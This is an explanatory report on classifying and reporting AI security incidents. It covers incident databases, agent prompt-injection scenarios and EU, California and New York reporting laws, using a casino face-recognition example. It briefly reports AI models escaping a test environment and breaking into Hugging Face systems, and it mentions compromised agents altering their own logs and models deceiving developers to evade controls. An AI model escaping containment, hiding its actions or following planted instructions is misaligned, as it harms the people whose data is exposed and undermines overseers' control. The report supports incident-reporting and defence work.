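By either test, Woodruff's arrest was a safety failure. C's case can involve both kinds of failure. C defeats the casino's cameras, which is a security failure, and if C then assaults a guest, the system has also failed to protect someone outside it, which is a safety failure. Lin and colleagues give the similar example of a hijacked car that crashes. They also describe the reverse, in which an attacker exploits a weakness that began as a safety problem. C does this if the developers trained the system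 on too few pictures of people in dark glasses.

A fix for one problem can cause another. If the casino lowers its matching threshold to catch more people in sunglasses, it will also stop more innocent guests. If a company has separate safety and security teams, one team could easily create work for the other without noticing.

The labels don't reliably show which kind of event a document covers. Lin and colleagues point out that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use as a safety matter, and California's law on "critical safety incidents" includes some break-ins.

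### Testing the reporting form

Bieringer and colleagues designed their form after asking 12 specialists in mid-2024 what they would want from one. The vulnerability section covers the model's version, its intended use and where its data, code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) came from. The incident section covers who had access to the system, which defences were in place, whether anyone acted deliberately, and what harm followed.

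Three of the authors used the form to label five incidents from existing databases. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels that coders share by the number that any of them used. Scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 and averaged about 0.71, which is what two coders would score if they shared five of the seven labels they used between them. ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders was about 0.55, so Bieringer and colleagues recommend it only as an aid.

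The coders classified only five incidents, using a form they had helped to write. They disagreed most about harm, which two of them knew less about than the third. Because the definition uses harm to decide whether an event is an incident, coders who can't agree on whether a wrongly stopped customer's rights were violated won't agree on whether to count the event.

In early feedback, some people found the form bureaucratic or said that a reporter might not know or want to share some of the requested information. ETSI, a European standards body, still chose the taxonomy behind the form in late 2025 as the basis for a standard on exchanging information about AI incidents. In one part of their paper, Bieringer and colleagues describe the standard as established, but in another they write as if it still needs acceptance.

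### What the databases contain

Bieringer and colleagues also compared nine existing collections. The table shows seven of them, as they stood in July 2026.

| Collection | Entries | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Over 16,600 | Research papers and media |
| Huntr | Over 2,300 | Submissions from registered users |
| AI Risk Database (MITRE) | Over 2,000 | Submissions from registered users |
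| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Over 1,500 | Research papers and media |
| AI Incident Database | Over 1,500 | Research papers and media |
| Survey by Grosse and colleagues | 32 | Anonymous reports |
| MITRE case studies | 31 | Research papers and media |

These numbers can't be added together or used as a count of attacks. The largest collection includes ethical problems and uses of AI to harm people, as well as attacks on AI. Most of the collections depend on what journalists or researchers choose to write about, so a casino that quietly fixes its cameras won't appear.

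The size of a database can be unclear. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) found 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports on AVID's website, far fewer than the 1,500 entries in the table. The two counts may cover different material. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes efforts to catalogue AI vulnerabilities and incidents as fragmented. It reports only two machine learning entries in CVE, the main public list of software vulnerabilities. That figure looks out of date or very narrow in scope, since Pustozerova and colleagues name four CVE entries for AI assistants and agents alone.

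According to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), the AI Incident Database held 759 incidents in September 2024, roughly double its total less than two years earlier. Far more people used AI by then, and journalists wrote about it more, so the growth is weak evidence that attacks became more common.

In *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, Tuovinen and Halunen (2024) tried to find out how often people exploit AI vulnerabilities in practice. In November 2023, they searched four collections of AI incidents and two of ordinary cybersecurity incidents. They counted an entry only if it described a real event in which someone deliberately exploited a weakness in the AI part of a system and caused demonstrable harm.

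Only six entries met all four conditions in full. Another 27 met three of them fully and one partly, and eight had too little detail to judge. The six were:

- users who taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post hate speech;
- people who altered posts to get COVID-19 disinformation past Facebook's filters;
- users who took over a Twitter bot with prompt injection;
- people who uploaded altered copies of a suicide video to TikTok;
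- the fraudsters who fooled the Shanghai tax office's face check;
- someone who replaced a component of PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, with malicious code.

The last two cases fit poorly. The PyTorch attacker exploited the way programmers download software, not a weakness in a model, and Tuovinen and Halunen say they excluded traditional vulnerabilities in AI systems. The Shanghai fraudsters' fake video also relied on a weakness outside the recognition model. On a strict reading, only four cases remain, and two of those are content-filter evasions that many platforms would treat as moderation issues.

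The search found no relevant entries in the two ordinary cybersecurity databases. Tuovinen and Halunen suggest that attacks on AI may have been rare, victims may have hidden them, reports may have gone elsewhere, or the search may have missed them. They assume that each explains part of the result. The search is three years old, and the spread of AI agents has since given attackers many more targets, so the result shouldn't count as evidence that such attacks are rare now.

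They also acknowledge that someone who confuses face recognition without criminal intent can claim to be opting out of data collection. B and D would meet their condition about deliberately exploiting a weakness, but normally not their condition about harm.

### When the compromised system is an agent

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as email or a web browser. Pustozerova and colleagues collected the views of 23 experts on what a report about a compromised agent should contain. They begin by noting that most ordinary security reports assume a malicious person exploits a weakness and harms the system's operator, an assumption that fits agents poorly.

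An attacker may never interact with the agent directly. For example, someone plants an instruction in a document, and the agent reads it days later and sends a customer's files to a stranger, using permissions the customer gave it. The customer is harmed, and the agent's operator may not notice. An incident report that names only an attacker and a victim would leave out the tool that sent the files, the memory that stored the instruction and the person whose permissions the agent used.

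An incident can also happen when no single component is faulty. One agent might summarise a document accurately, a second might treat the summary as an order, and a third might carry out that order correctly, but together they leak data. In other cases, an agent follows a dangerous instruction from a user it has good reason to trust. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, whether that is a security incident depends on the threat model.

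An AI agent can itself be the intruder. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outsider attacked OpenAI. It is unclear whether the event meets Bieringer and colleagues' definition, which requires that someone or something affect the security of an AI system. They say their taxonomy doesn't yet cover agents or offensive uses of AI.

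To reconstruct such events, Pustozerova and colleagues want reports to include the agent's messages and reasoning, what it read and wrote, the tools it used, who delegated the task, and how much freedom it had. They distinguish the freedom the design allowed from the freedom the agent had at the time. An agent whose design let it publish code by itself may still have waited for a person's approval, which changes who could have prevented the harm.

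Detailed incident reports and logs create new risks. Someone could attack a company just to force it to reveal secrets in the report that follows, and a compromised agent might alter its own logs. Deleting logs too soon is also risky. The EU AI Act sets a minimum of six months for keeping them, but an attacker who slowly plants instructions in an agent's memory may have started before the oldest remaining log.

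The equivalent history for a camera would be the stored picture, the score, the threshold, the software version and what the guard did next. An operator who keeps only the words "no match" couldn't work out whether C's sunglasses, a dirty lens or an inattentive guard let C in.

### Reporting duties in Europe

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attacks, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". That wording is very close to Goodfellow's definition of adversarial examples. But the Act's reporting rules cover a manipulated input only if it leads to serious harm.

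DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) and notes criticism that many of its terms are vague. It means an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
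- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The provider must report immediately after establishing that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

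The reporting duty in Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement*. But an amending law postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, which are in Chapter III of the Act. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including many biometric ones, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 15 is in that chapter, so the duty to report harm applies before the duty to resist attacks.

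The rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are also in Chapter III, so a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on until December 2027. White & Case stress that the delay is limited to Chapter III, which favours the opposite reading.

The Act told the European Commission to issue guidance on serious incidents by 2 August 2025, but the Commission was still collecting comments on a draft that November. Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the draft's examples of an incident or malfunction include misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy. This resembles the broad meaning of integrity in Bieringer and colleagues' definition, and here too it is mainly the harm condition that limits what counts as a serious incident.

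Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. If a jailbreak helped someone commit a killing, the developer might have to report it. If a tester found a universal jailbreak, OpenAI might pay $50,000 for it, but it wouldn't count as a serious incident if nobody used it to cause harm.

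OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, consider that event reportable but warn that future ones may not be. Pustozerova and colleagues similarly point out that most known vulnerabilities in agents fall outside Article 73 unless they lead to one of the listed harms.

### California and New York

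California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident to the state:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without authorisation, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
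- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. A jailbreak could trigger a report if it helped cause a disaster on that scale, but planted text that made an assistant leak one customer's emails would not. Reports are usually due within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

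New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The amended act is modelled on California's law, so the main practical difference for incidents involving manipulated inputs is the shorter reporting deadline.

### A banned guest injures someone

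Suppose a casino in the EU has banned C for hitting another guest. C returns in ordinary sunglasses, the cameras find no match, and C fractures someone's skull.

The casino's software searches passing faces for people on a list, a use the EU AI Act treats as high-risk. The false non-match is a misclassification, so under the draft guidance it can count as an incident or malfunction. A fractured skull is surely serious harm to health. The causal link is the hardest part. The missed match probably led to the injury, at least indirectly, if guards normally turn away everyone the cameras recognise, but the link is weaker if they ignore half of the alerts.

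If the classification rules apply, the software's developer would probably have to report the injury. The developer may not know about the assault, though, because it happened at the casino. The Act will require the casino to inform the developer, but that duty is in Chapter III, which has been delayed. The 15 days to report could therefore start when the casino learns of the assault, even though the casino doesn't yet have to tell the developer.

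Neither American law would require a report if the same thing happened in California or New York, because a face matcher isn't a frontier model. Even if the casino used one to compare faces, C didn't touch the model's weights, its developer didn't lose control of it, and one injured guest falls far short of a catastrophe.

| Law | Who reports | Usual deadline | Report C's assault? |
|---|---|---|---|
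| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | 15 days | Probably, if the high-risk rules apply |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a very powerful general-purpose model | Without undue delay | Possibly, if the software uses such a model |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | 15 days | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | 72 hours | No |

Under European law, the provider's duty to report doesn't depend on C's intent. The duty would be the same if C had worn the glasses to block the sun, or if a dirty lens had hidden C's face. If C had deliberately fooled the cameras, played cards and gone home, there would probably be nothing to report. The law therefore doesn't require anyone to infer intent from a picture, but the authorities won't hear about most successful evasions.

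### Counting too much or too little

A broad definition fills a database with useless entries. Tuovinen and Halunen found an AVID entry about ChatGPT failing to follow a user's restrictions on wording, and others that contained only placeholder text or described the wrong case. An analyst looking for attacks has to read and discard them all. At E's office, the one intruder would be hard to find among a year's 10,000 wrong rejections.

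Overcounting also harms the people counted. If a shop records every covered face as a security incident, it will build a file on customers who cover their faces because of an eye condition, the cold or a dislike of cameras. As when presentation attack detectors look for rare attacks, most of the suspicion would fall on people who had done nothing wrong. The shop might also have to keep their pictures as evidence, and so watch customers who avoid cameras more closely than others.

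Counting too little hides patterns. Suppose someone sells frames that get banned people into casinos, and one entry in 100 leads to harm serious enough to report. If the entries are independent, the chance that 50 of them produce no report is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

so the frames would more likely than not have worked 50 times before any authority heard of them. Each casino might have noticed one odd entry and thought nothing of it. The software's developer would have little reason to fix a weakness that hadn't yet appeared in any report.

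Reports of near misses would reveal the pattern earlier. Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation, which combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, removes identifying details and avoids punishing the people who report. They also suggest replacing written accounts with broad categories, so that readers can't easily identify a company from a rare combination of details.

Aviation is an encouraging model, but casinos have less reason to cooperate than airlines do. An airline benefits when its rivals learn how to avoid a crash, because a crash at any airline frightens passengers. A casino that admits its cameras can be beaten may attract more banned gamblers and embarrass itself in front of its regulator. Removing the casino's name from the report would reduce the embarrassment, but the report would still have to describe which frames defeated which version of the software, and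 that information would help banned gamblers as much as it helps the developer.
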